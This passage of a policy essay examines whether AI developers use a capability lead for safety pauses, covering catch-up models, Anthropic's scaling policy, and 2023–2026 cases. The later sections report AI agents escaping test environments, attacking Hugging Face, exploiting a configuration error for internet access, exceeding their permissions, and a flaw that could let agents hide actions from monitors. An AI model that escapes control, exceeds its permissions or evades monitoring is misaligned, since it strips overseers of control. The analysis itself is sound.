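If the leader slows to 1.0 point a month, the gap shrinks until it settles at 0.4 / 0.15, or about 2.7 points, and the leader stays in front as long as it keeps that pace. If the leader stops completely, the follower closes the gap at 1.2 points a month at first, then slows towards 0.6 as there is less left to copy. The follower overtakes after ln(2) / 0.15, or about 4.6 months, so the leader can pause for longer than the 3.3 months its lead appears to be.

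The result depends heavily on how much the follower copies. The table compares this follower with one that copies nothing and one that does no research of its own, all starting 4 points behind.

| | Gains 1.2 a month by itself | Gains 0.6 plus 15% of the gap | Gains only 30% of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader continues at 1.2 | Gap stays at 4 | Gap stays at 4 | Gap stays at 4 |
| Leader slows to 1.0 | Overtakes after 20 months | Gap settles at 2.7 | Gap settles at 3.3 |
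| Leader stops | Overtakes after 3.3 months | Overtakes after 4.6 months | Never overtakes |

The three followers look identical until the leader slows down, so a leader can't tell from the gap alone which kind it faces. If it has several rivals, the length of a safe pause depends on which would overtake it first. For OpenAI or Anthropic, that is probably another American company, with its own chips and research staff. Like the earlier example of a six-month lead, the model assumes that the follower doesn't speed up in response to a pause.

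### Whether self-improving AI widens the lead

With recursive self-improvement, the leader's best model is also its best research tool, and Anthropic argues that this will make leads grow. A company with more chips can run more experiments and discover more efficient algorithms, which let it do more with the same chips. This cycle speeds up as models do more of the research. Anthropic thinks America could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China if it acted now against chip smuggling and distillation. Anthropic would benefit from those policies, but Epoch AI also thinks AI-run research could widen the gap in the next few years, even if the ratio of computing power stays the same.

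The economist Parker Whitfill has pointed out that a rival could use the leader's own models to overtake it. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7, uses GPT-7 to train GPT-8, and then releases GPT-8. A fast follower could use GPT-8 to train its own GPT-9 and take the lead without having paid to develop any of the earlier models. Whitfill asks what legal or technical means OpenAI would have to stop it. Anthropic's paper gives his argument some support, since in its pessimistic scenario for 2028, Chinese labs approach parity partly by using American models for their own AI research.

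In the invented model, much depends on who can use the new research tools. Suppose these tools double the leader's pace to 2.4 points a month.

- If the follower gets no benefit from them, the gap grows from 4 points to 12, which is five months at the new pace.
- If they also double the follower's own research, from 0.6 to 1.2 points a month, the gap settles at 8 points. That is still 3.3 months, as before.
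- If they double the speed at which it copies as well, from 15% to 30% of the gap a month, the gap goes back to 4 points and the lead falls to 1.7 months.

The leader can defend itself by keeping GPT-8 for its own research and selling a weaker model, or by limiting how much each customer can use GPT-8. Having fewer chips would also hold the follower back, because with a tenth of the leader's computing power it could run only about a tenth as many copies of the same model. In Gan's model, where four times the computing power doubles the pace of research, a tenfold advantage would let the leader do research about three times as fast as the follower. Whitfill's scenario is therefore a bigger threat when the follower has about as many chips as the leader, and when the leader sells its best model as soon as it is ready.

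### Holding on to a margin

A leader can try to slow diffusion by publishing less, but it has to start early. In the invented model, if the leader cuts off all copying when it pauses, the follower needs 6.7 months to overtake it instead of 4.6. If the leader instead halves the copying rate and continues at full speed, the gap grows from 4 points to about 6.4 within a year and eventually to 8.

Secrecy has drawbacks for the leader and for everyone else. Bostrom notes that researchers prefer to work where they can publish, so a secretive company may find it harder to hire the best ones. Outsiders also can't contribute to safety work they know nothing about. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) writes that many people fear concentrating the power to create AGI and determine its values, and she thinks this fear is justified. Bostrom prefers partial openness, in which outsiders can help with a project's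 safety work and supervise its plans while it keeps its capability research private.

Restricting the release of the best models can protect a larger margin. Suppose the leader releases every model three months late, and the follower learns only from released models. The follower stays 4 points behind the public model, and the leader's private model is another 3.6 points ahead, so the full gap is 7.6 points. If the leader then pauses development and releases nothing further, the follower needs 4.6 months to reach the public model and another six to reach the private one. The leader can therefore pause for 10.6 months before the follower catches up, instead of the 4.6 months it would have without the release delay.

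Real followers may be harder to hold off. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, which may have slowed followers down, but a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.3, came close to it in less than six months. When Anthropic's security team tested the models on a sample of difficult hacking tasks, Mythos Preview took full control of the target program in 6% of trials and GLM-5.3 in 4%, while GLM-5.2 never did (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 kept a clearer lead at building working attacks. It scored 78.0% to GLM-5.3's 54.4%, though the two were almost level at finding vulnerabilities, according to figures from GLM's developer in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

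The leader also gives up income, some of which would have paid for chips and research. Lambert doubts that any leading company will soon stop selling access to its models through an API, the interface that lets customers build on them. Customers who would put the model to good use also have to wait. Anthropic reports that the Firefox browser's developers, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

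A company can keep selling its model while withholding the parts that are most useful to copy. Google stopped showing users the full reasoning of its Gemini models, even though outside researchers had been building on it. Interconnects says the likely reason was fear of distillation. Companies can also look for suspicious patterns of use. Fudan University describes reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information through an industry body to help detect such patterns. Lambert thinks stopping distillation completely is almost impossible as long as the models are on sale.

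Security against theft matters most to a leader that intends to pause. In the invented model, a leader that loses its whole lead to theft but carries on at full speed regains half of it in 4.6 months. If the theft happens during a pause, the follower moves ahead at once, and the leader has to give up the safety work or accept second place. Strict security slows the leader's research because fewer people can work with its best models, so the leader gives up some of its lead to protect the rest.

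## Safety commitments that depend on being ahead

Anthropic has made the margin argument part of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out how it intends to manage catastrophic risks from its models. Under the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic promises to delay a dangerous model, but only while the company is well ahead of its competitors. It dropped a broader promise from earlier versions in February 2026, partly because it thought less careful developers might overtake a company that stopped alone.

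### What Anthropic promised before 2026

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, and eleven others have since followed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted theirs within a few months.

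Under the policy, if a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training or hold the model back until they were. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls this "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

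The promise always had an exception, and Williams and Freund trace how it grew. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the risk. The company would also have to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become and press the US government to act.

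### Why it changed the policy

Anthropic describes the problem as one of collective action. It argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. This is the second premise of the margin argument, that a developer with a close rival will either make sacrifices for safety in vain or make none.

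Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons for the change. Its models could now pass most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were released before the trials finished. Governments had been slow to act, and some of the safeguards for more advanced models might be impossible for one company to build. RAND, a research organisation, had judged that its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, was "currently not possible".

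Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but, as Williams and Freund explain, changed the starting point for future ones. It used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors didn't match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and promises to strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

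### The three scenarios

Those conditional promises are in Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
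| Competitors have strong safety measures | Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and to delay until it can |
| General upleveling | Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

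Only the first scenario depends on Anthropic having a lead. The second depends on how careful its competitors are, so it could bind Anthropic even in last place. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a careful leader. That promise applies when OpenAI is behind, which is nearly the opposite of the first scenario's condition. If both companies kept their word and Anthropic were that leader, OpenAI's withdrawal would make Anthropic hold back for longer.

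A model counts as "highly capable" here if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. It does so if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress at least doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and is likely to accelerate further. The November 2026 report that Anthropic's pace had doubled would therefore matter a great deal if the doubling lasted and AI research tools caused it.

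The definition leaves out other dangerous abilities. If Anthropic were a year ahead with a model that made it much easier to design new biological weapons, the promise about its lead would not apply unless the model also crossed the research threshold. Anthropic would still have to apply the safeguards it promises regardless of what competitors do, but it would not have to use its lead to build better ones.

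Once the promise applies, Anthropic would have to argue convincingly that nobody, including teams backed by the most powerful states, had become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. It would have to make the same case for its own staff, up to the chief executive, and for the model acting by itself. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the policy's rewrite, doubts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that this is achievable soon. He sees no plausible way to protect models from state-backed attackers within about two years without a pause, potentially of years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. No developer has a lead of years, so a delay under this clause would probably end because the lead ran out, before the safety work was finished.

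None of the three scenarios requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is where danger should be greatest under the margin argument. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it may still consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, and in Version 3.4 it says it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. No specific condition would trigger such a pause, but the statement may still influence what Anthropic does. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026 for safety work. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it also paused the general release of new advanced models.

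### Testing the lead clause

Suppose Anthropic and a rival are each a month away from a highly capable model, and neither can show that its model is safe. Because Anthropic has no lead and its rival doesn't have strong safety measures, the appendix doesn't require Anthropic to wait. If the rival had adopted the same appendix, it wouldn't have to wait either. In the 2013 race model, there is likewise no safety at all when two teams are level.

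The tie could end if the rival stopped and Anthropic had clear evidence that neither the rival nor anyone else would soon build such a model. Anthropic would then be in the lead and would have to hold back too. One company's pause could then lead to another's, somewhat as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leader waits because it expects its rival to show restraint once they are level. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, so the pause is poor evidence of what it will do soon.

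A leader also can't see its rivals' unreleased models. Suppose Anthropic is eight months ahead, but its closest rival has released nothing for five months. The rival may have stalled, or it may be about to finish a model as good as Anthropic's. Anthropic would not have clear evidence either way, so the promise would not apply, even though Anthropic would have plenty of time to spend on safety.

The wording also makes a delay easier to end than to start. Anthropic needs clear evidence about its competitors before it has to delay, but the delay lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A credible rumour about a rival's model might therefore end a delay, even though it would not be enough to require one.

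The lead can also disappear halfway through. Even if nothing unexpected happens, a pause uses up the lead, so the promise has a built-in limit. If Anthropic is L months ahead and considers any lead above S months significant, the longest delay it has promised is

L − S

months, assuming that its rivals keep to their old pace. With a lead of six months and a cut-off of three, Anthropic has promised to wait three months. If the safety work takes six, it could stop halfway and release the model with half the work done and half its lead gone. With a cut-off of one month it would wait up to five months, and with a cut-off of five only one.

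Anthropic gives no number for S and doesn't define "soon" or "imminently", although the promise depends on both terms. The best hint comes from Amodei, who, in Mathur's account, called the six-week delay in late 2026 substantial, given that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If six weeks is substantial, a three-month lead could reasonably count as significant. However, Amodei was explaining a delay, and he might judge differently if he had to decide whether the company was obliged to begin one.

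By then Anthropic would have a strong commercial reason to conclude that its lead is insignificant. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company has filed to go public, and a long delay to its best model would cost it revenue. The filing might also make it harder to play down a lead, since a company that tells investors it is far ahead can't easily deny it elsewhere. Anthropic could avoid the question of its lead by judging that its model falls just short of "highly capable". The definition of that term leaves room for this because it depends on how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

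### Who decides

The appendix doesn't name a person or body to decide whether a lead is significant. Anthropic writes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. In general, its Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, interprets the policy. The officer and the chief executive make the final decision about development and release. They also approve the company's Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months.

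If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a risky model mainly because other companies' models are already dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. The report must also compare Anthropic's current and future models with those of its competitors, so the company's estimate of its lead should be in writing. If the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, at least one independent reviewer must see the full version. The Trust can request an outside review in other cases.

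The reviewer can disagree publicly but can't block a release. Anthropic will ask for comments within 30 days, about a third of a three-month lead. The board can also change the policy itself after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic doesn't have to publish the new version until the day it takes effect, so a company that wanted to escape its promise could do so quickly, though not secretly.

### Would a lone pause have helped?

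Karnofsky had wanted to drop the old promise for about a year. He thinks it is a mistake for responsible developers to slow down when others won't. In his view, some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. He allows that a few developers far ahead of everyone else might be able to slow down somewhat, which is roughly the first scenario. But he says this was never a major part of what he hoped such policies would achieve.

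Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would work as a warning. He expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can neither show that its model is safe nor convince outsiders that it is dangerous. A company that paused then would seem to be raising a false alarm. He can imagine cases where pausing alone would be the best warning, but he doesn't want Anthropic to commit to it in advance.

Williams and Freund put more weight on what a pause would have signaled. They argue that it would have been credible evidence that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have pushed others to act. A report in which the company admits to unacceptable risk while carrying on won't have the same effect. They are probably right that a sacrifice is more convincing than a written statement. Whether anyone would act on a pause depends on what other evidence they can see. Five months after Karnofsky wrote, OpenAI's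 agents attacked Hugging Face. An incident like that is much easier for outsiders to understand than an ambiguous biology test, so the grey zone may be shorter than he expected.

Karnofsky's argument about honesty is harder to dismiss. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to slow down or stop if it had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were not that capable or that the safeguards would be good enough, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. Williams and Freund see a similar danger in keeping the promise and relying on the exception, since Anthropic would then have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

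The change reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. A developer in a close race can now admit that its model is dangerous without having to stop, but for a developer with a clear lead, admitting that its model is highly capable still triggers the delay. Anthropic would therefore have the strongest incentive to understate a model's abilities when it had the most time to make the model safe.

### Is it still a commitment?

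thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that Anthropic was right to announce the change before it had to break the old promise. His complaint is that people had relied on that promise, and that Anthropic had benefited from their doing so. Oliver Habryka, a critic whom he quotes, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, once wrote that the conditions under which it would pause were "very clear". Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, and that he never claimed they wouldn't move.

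Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to think Anthropic had made a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Williams and Freund are less troubled by the loss, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause and partly because of the exception. They reacted negatively at first, but came to prefer an honest statement of the constraints to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They wish Anthropic had promised more of what it can do alone, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to its safety goals.

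The old exception and the new policy differ more than this suggests. As thezvi points out, Anthropic could previously lower its safeguards only if another developer had crossed a threshold or was about to, whereas now it is willing to cross one first. He is right about a close race, but if Anthropic were clearly ahead, the new policy's first scenario would still require it to hold back. His description therefore doesn't fit the case where a lead matters most.

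He also argues that Anthropic should stop using the word "committed" and say that it is "intending" to do these things. The wording matters to competitors as well as critics, because a rival deciding whether to slow down has to guess whether Anthropic would use a lead for safety, and it knows that Anthropic has already withdrawn one promise before having to fulfill it. The clause is still useful as a public standard. If Anthropic released a highly capable model while claiming a long lead, anyone could ask to see its argument that the risk was contained.

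The change may also affect what other developers promise. Many of them modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that these developers will weaken their commitments without adding anything like the Risk Reports. Karnofsky hopes other companies will adopt similar policies. He doesn't believe any frontier company would slow down much on its own because of a policy like this, so he thinks little would be lost if companies admitted that they wouldn't.

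Anthropic may soon add rules that depend less on being ahead. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company is working on a policy that covers the speed of research as well as the release of dangerous models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes laws with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If such limits applied to every developer, Anthropic could slow down at the research threshold without first having to prove it was ahead.

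## What developers have done when ahead and when closely pursued

If the margin argument is right, developers should avoid safety work that takes a lot of time or money when a rival is close behind, and do more of it when they have a comfortable lead. Their conduct fits this only loosely. OpenAI seems to have spent less time testing its models when the race tightened in 2025, but both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in 2026, when neither had a large lead. OpenAI's lead with GPT-4 was the longest anyone has measured, but during it the company made a safety pledge that it apparently didn't keep.

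The evidence consists of fewer than a dozen cases, and nearly all have a commercial explanation as well as a safety one.

### Google and Anthropic before ChatGPT

Google had working chatbots long before most people could use one. It described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and demonstrated its successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, but let only small groups outside the company try LaMDA. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Counting from the LaMDA demonstration, Google led by 18 months. This is a generous estimate, because OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020 and could probably have made a chatbot sooner.

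CNBC reported that Google's executives told staff in December 2022 that they were waiting to release a chatbot because Google's reputation would suffer more than a start-up's if the chatbot made things up. But Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and opened it to the public in March 2023. According to Bloomberg, an employee who had tested Bard had asked the company not to launch it.

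The speed of the reversal suggests that a close rival makes a developer less careful. It is weaker evidence that Google had been using its lead for safety. Google had trained LaMDA to avoid harmful and unfounded answers, but Bard still got a fact about a telescope wrong in its launch advertisement. Google also earned most of its money from search advertising, and a chatbot that answers questions directly could take away that income. A company that cared only about protecting its main business would have behaved in much the same way before and after ChatGPT.

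Anthropic also held back a chatbot. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei recalls that just before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic could have released first but chose to wait a little because it wasn't sure it wanted to start a race. He thinks the delay had "real commercial consequences". Anthropic put Claude on sale in March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4.

If Amodei's account is right, Anthropic gave up a commercial advantage without having a safe lead. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so it was probably already ahead, though not publicly, while Anthropic was deciding whether to release first. According to the margin argument, a developer in this position might hold back, but its restraint will achieve nothing. ChatGPT's release did start the race anyway. However, Amodei was describing his own company's good behaviour some years later,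 and Anthropic, a young company in 2022, may instead have held back because it didn't have enough chips to serve millions of users.

### OpenAI's year in front

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, about seven months after finishing it, and said it had spent six of those months making the model safer and more useful. More than 50 outside experts looked for dangerous behaviour, and one group tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. This was a long test by current standards, and OpenAI was probably ahead of all its rivals at the time.

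The wait was shorter than it looks, though, because Microsoft was already running a version of GPT-4 in Bing in February, five weeks before the official release. Much of the work also made GPT-4 a better product. As with InstructGPT, OpenAI had to teach the model to follow instructions before many people would want to pay for it, so even a company that cared nothing about safety would have spent some of those months on this work.

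OpenAI's behavior after the release is a better test, because by then it could see that it was well ahead. In April 2023 Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. OpenAI may have been using its lead to work on safety, but it may also have been waiting for more chips or busy turning GPT-4 into products. It spent much of the year adding plug-ins to ChatGPT and building a cheaper version of GPT-4.

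In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent systems, spread over four years. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, would lead the new team together. The promise didn't cover any computing power OpenAI acquired later, so if the company's total grew tenfold over those four years, the team's share would fall to 2%.

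Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. According to press reports that month, which cited people who knew the team's work, OpenAI had turned down the team's requests for far less than 20%. The Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, also lists the allocation as never fully delivered. Only OpenAI's usage records could confirm how much computing power the team received, but Leike was in a good position to know.

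This is probably the best evidence against the idea that a developer with a lead will choose to use it for safety. For most of the team's ten months, no rival had a better model, and the company had publicly promised the resources. Perhaps OpenAI felt less secure than it now looks on the index, since it couldn't see what Google and Anthropic had in development. But a developer will nearly always be unsure what its rivals are developing, and if that uncertainty stops it from using a year's lead for safety, a lead of a few months won't achieve much.

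### Shorter tests in 2025

By the spring of 2025 the race was much closer, and Google briefly took first place from OpenAI on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In April the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to examine some models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One of GPT-4's testers told the paper that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

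Comparing OpenAI with itself over time removes many of the differences between companies. As its lead shrank, so did the time it allowed for tests, which fits the margin argument. But GPT-4 was the first model of its kind, and people had to invent many of the tests as they went along. OpenAI also had some form of o3 by December 2024, when it announced the model four months before release, so competition doesn't fully explain why testers had so little time with it. However, they could not test the final version until it existed.

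Developers also became less willing to promise restraint. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some now made the decision to pause depend on what competitors did. Two of the four companies nevertheless paused work in the six months after the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026.

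### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, some of these flaws had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to the model, so they could fix their software before attackers had anything comparable.

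Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was small. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also much better at hacking than earlier models. *It's a hurricane warning*, a news report from that summer, notes that OpenAI also limited its April model to trusted defenders at first. It also cites estimates that China would have a comparable model within 6 to 12 months at most. GLM-5.3 came close in less than six months.

This case fits the idea of a safety buffer better than any other in which a developer had some lead. The repairs were useful only if defenders made them before others could attack with similar models, and Firefox's developers, for example, fixed a great many bugs in that time. Anthropic's lead of a few weeks over OpenAI mattered less because OpenAI was also being careful. Anthropic delayed sales of one model without slowing its research on the next, so it gave up revenue but little of its lead in capability.

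According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), developers recoup much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months after its release, before rivals catch up and prices fall, so every week of delay is expensive. If rivals will catch up four months after the planned release date, a two-month delay halves that period.

Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons to restrict Mythos in April. Announcing a model that is too dangerous to sell is good publicity, and a very large model may be expensive to offer to everyone. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that on 12 June the US government barred Anthropic from releasing Mythos to foreigners, on national security grounds, and that it lifted the ban on 30 June. The April restrictions are therefore better evidence of what Anthropic wanted than the June ones.

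### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then checked each kind of work before allowing it to resume. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI later reported restarting that run on 28 August.

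On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. It responded by requiring stronger isolation for risky work and having other AI systems monitor its models during training. If the monitors flag a serious breach, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

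Besides the two-week pause in training, OpenAI's measures included monitoring, which it estimates adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity. If that activity makes up half of a training run, each such run needs about 10% more computing power. OpenAI also writes of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes experts who estimate that the computing for investigating the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million, though nobody outside the company knows the total. Other research and work on customer products continued.

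OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work into the new secure systems first, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company shifted resources towards safety. The slowdown was therefore closer to a pause that produces safety research than to one in which a company stops training and only serves its customers.

OpenAI paused even though it had no comfortable lead. When it and Anthropic released new flagship models in early September, the two were less than two months apart on the Epoch index. On a simple version of the margin argument, a company so close to its rival would not pause at all. However, OpenAI may not have had much choice. Its agents had attacked another company, and until it understood how they had got out, continuing as before could have led to another attack, followed by lawsuits and government action. According to Axios, Altman said the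 breach forced the pause. He also told reporters that no single event had been decisive and that signs of misalignment had been building up, according to 杨's Chinese-language report, *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*.

Competition for staff may have helped bring about the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, as saying that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without one. OpenAI's head of safety systems and several other people who worked on safety had recently left. In the margin argument, rivals are mainly a reason to hurry, but rivals that are hiring also give unhappy researchers somewhere to go, and a company can fall behind by losing them.

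The September pause was shorter and broader. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models after a research model used a configuration error that month to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that both resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They succeeded in several ways, using previously unknown software flaws that OpenAI repaired before it restarted.

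OpenAI alone decided that its security repairs were good enough to resume frontier training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards. Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes.

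In late September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. OpenAI may have given up more here than in either pause, because it lost a whole release. But a model that exceeds its permissions is also a bad product, and selling it so soon after the Hugging Face attack would have been a serious commercial risk.

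### What the pauses cost in position

OpenAI kept first place after its August pause, and GPT-6 Astra topped the Epoch index in September. In November, after the second pause and the cancelled release, Anthropic moved seven points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. The pauses were too short to explain a gap of that size.

| What the company paused | Length | Index points of progress at 14 a year |
|---|---|---|
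| OpenAI, August: reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | 2 weeks | 0.5 |
| OpenAI, September: reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | 0.4 |
| Anthropic, November to January: pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | 1.6 |

The last column overstates the effect of a pause because it assumes that all progress stopped, when other work went on. Even so, OpenAI's two pauses together come to a loss of about one point. Epoch AI's error range for a single model can span more than six points, so a loss that small would hardly show up in an index. OpenAI's first place in September therefore doesn't prove that a developer can pause without losing progress.

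The short pauses are therefore weak evidence against the claim that companies with close rivals would lose too much by putting safety first. A company can pause for two weeks without losing its place, particularly if going ahead would risk another scandal. At the same rate, it would lose about seven points during the six-month safety projects that Bostrom and Aschenbrenner imagine. No company has tried anything like that. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, which says that no laboratory is in a position to slow down alone. They can still be right about a delay of many months, even though OpenAI managed one of a few weeks.

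### Anthropic's change of position

On 14 August 2026, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks of its models. The company held that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in the report. Axios called this a "script flip", because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two companies in public.

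Anthropic soon began to slow down as well. It disclosed in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Claude models had also broken into outside systems during misconfigured tests, though unlike OpenAI's agents, they had not escaped from a closed environment. Amodei wrote in September that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

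On 30 November, Amodei announced the largest delay so far. Anthropic would postpone its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January at the earliest. He said Anthropic needed better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes from the announcement.

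Along with the delay, Anthropic reassigned technical staff. Mathur reports that it had already moved dozens to safety and security, mostly from teams that train and run its models, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. If those people stay in safety and security after January, capability research could easily lose more than six weeks.

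Anthropic has also adopted a trial rule that after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The rule targets recursive self-improvement, where an early start with a better research tool could matter a good deal. Two weeks is a short time to study a model, though, and Amodei calls the rule a small first step.

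It is unclear whether Anthropic was using up a lead. Claude Fable 5.2 had just set the record on the Epoch index, but OpenAI had already responded with a new model. If Anthropic was three months ahead, the delay would use up half of its lead. If it had no lead, it accepted the risk of falling behind, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the margin argument.

Public pressure is another possible explanation. Business Standard reports that two Anthropic employees resigned within a few weeks of each other before the September essay. One warned that companies were racing to build systems they might not be able to control, and the other that companies were underinvesting in safety. A delay could have helped Anthropic keep staff who agreed with them. It also gave Amodei an example for an essay calling for new laws. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public less than two weeks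 before the essay, and it went ahead with the delay even though this could have worried new investors. But Amodei writes only that the company "recently decided", so outsiders can't tell whether it made the decision before the sale.

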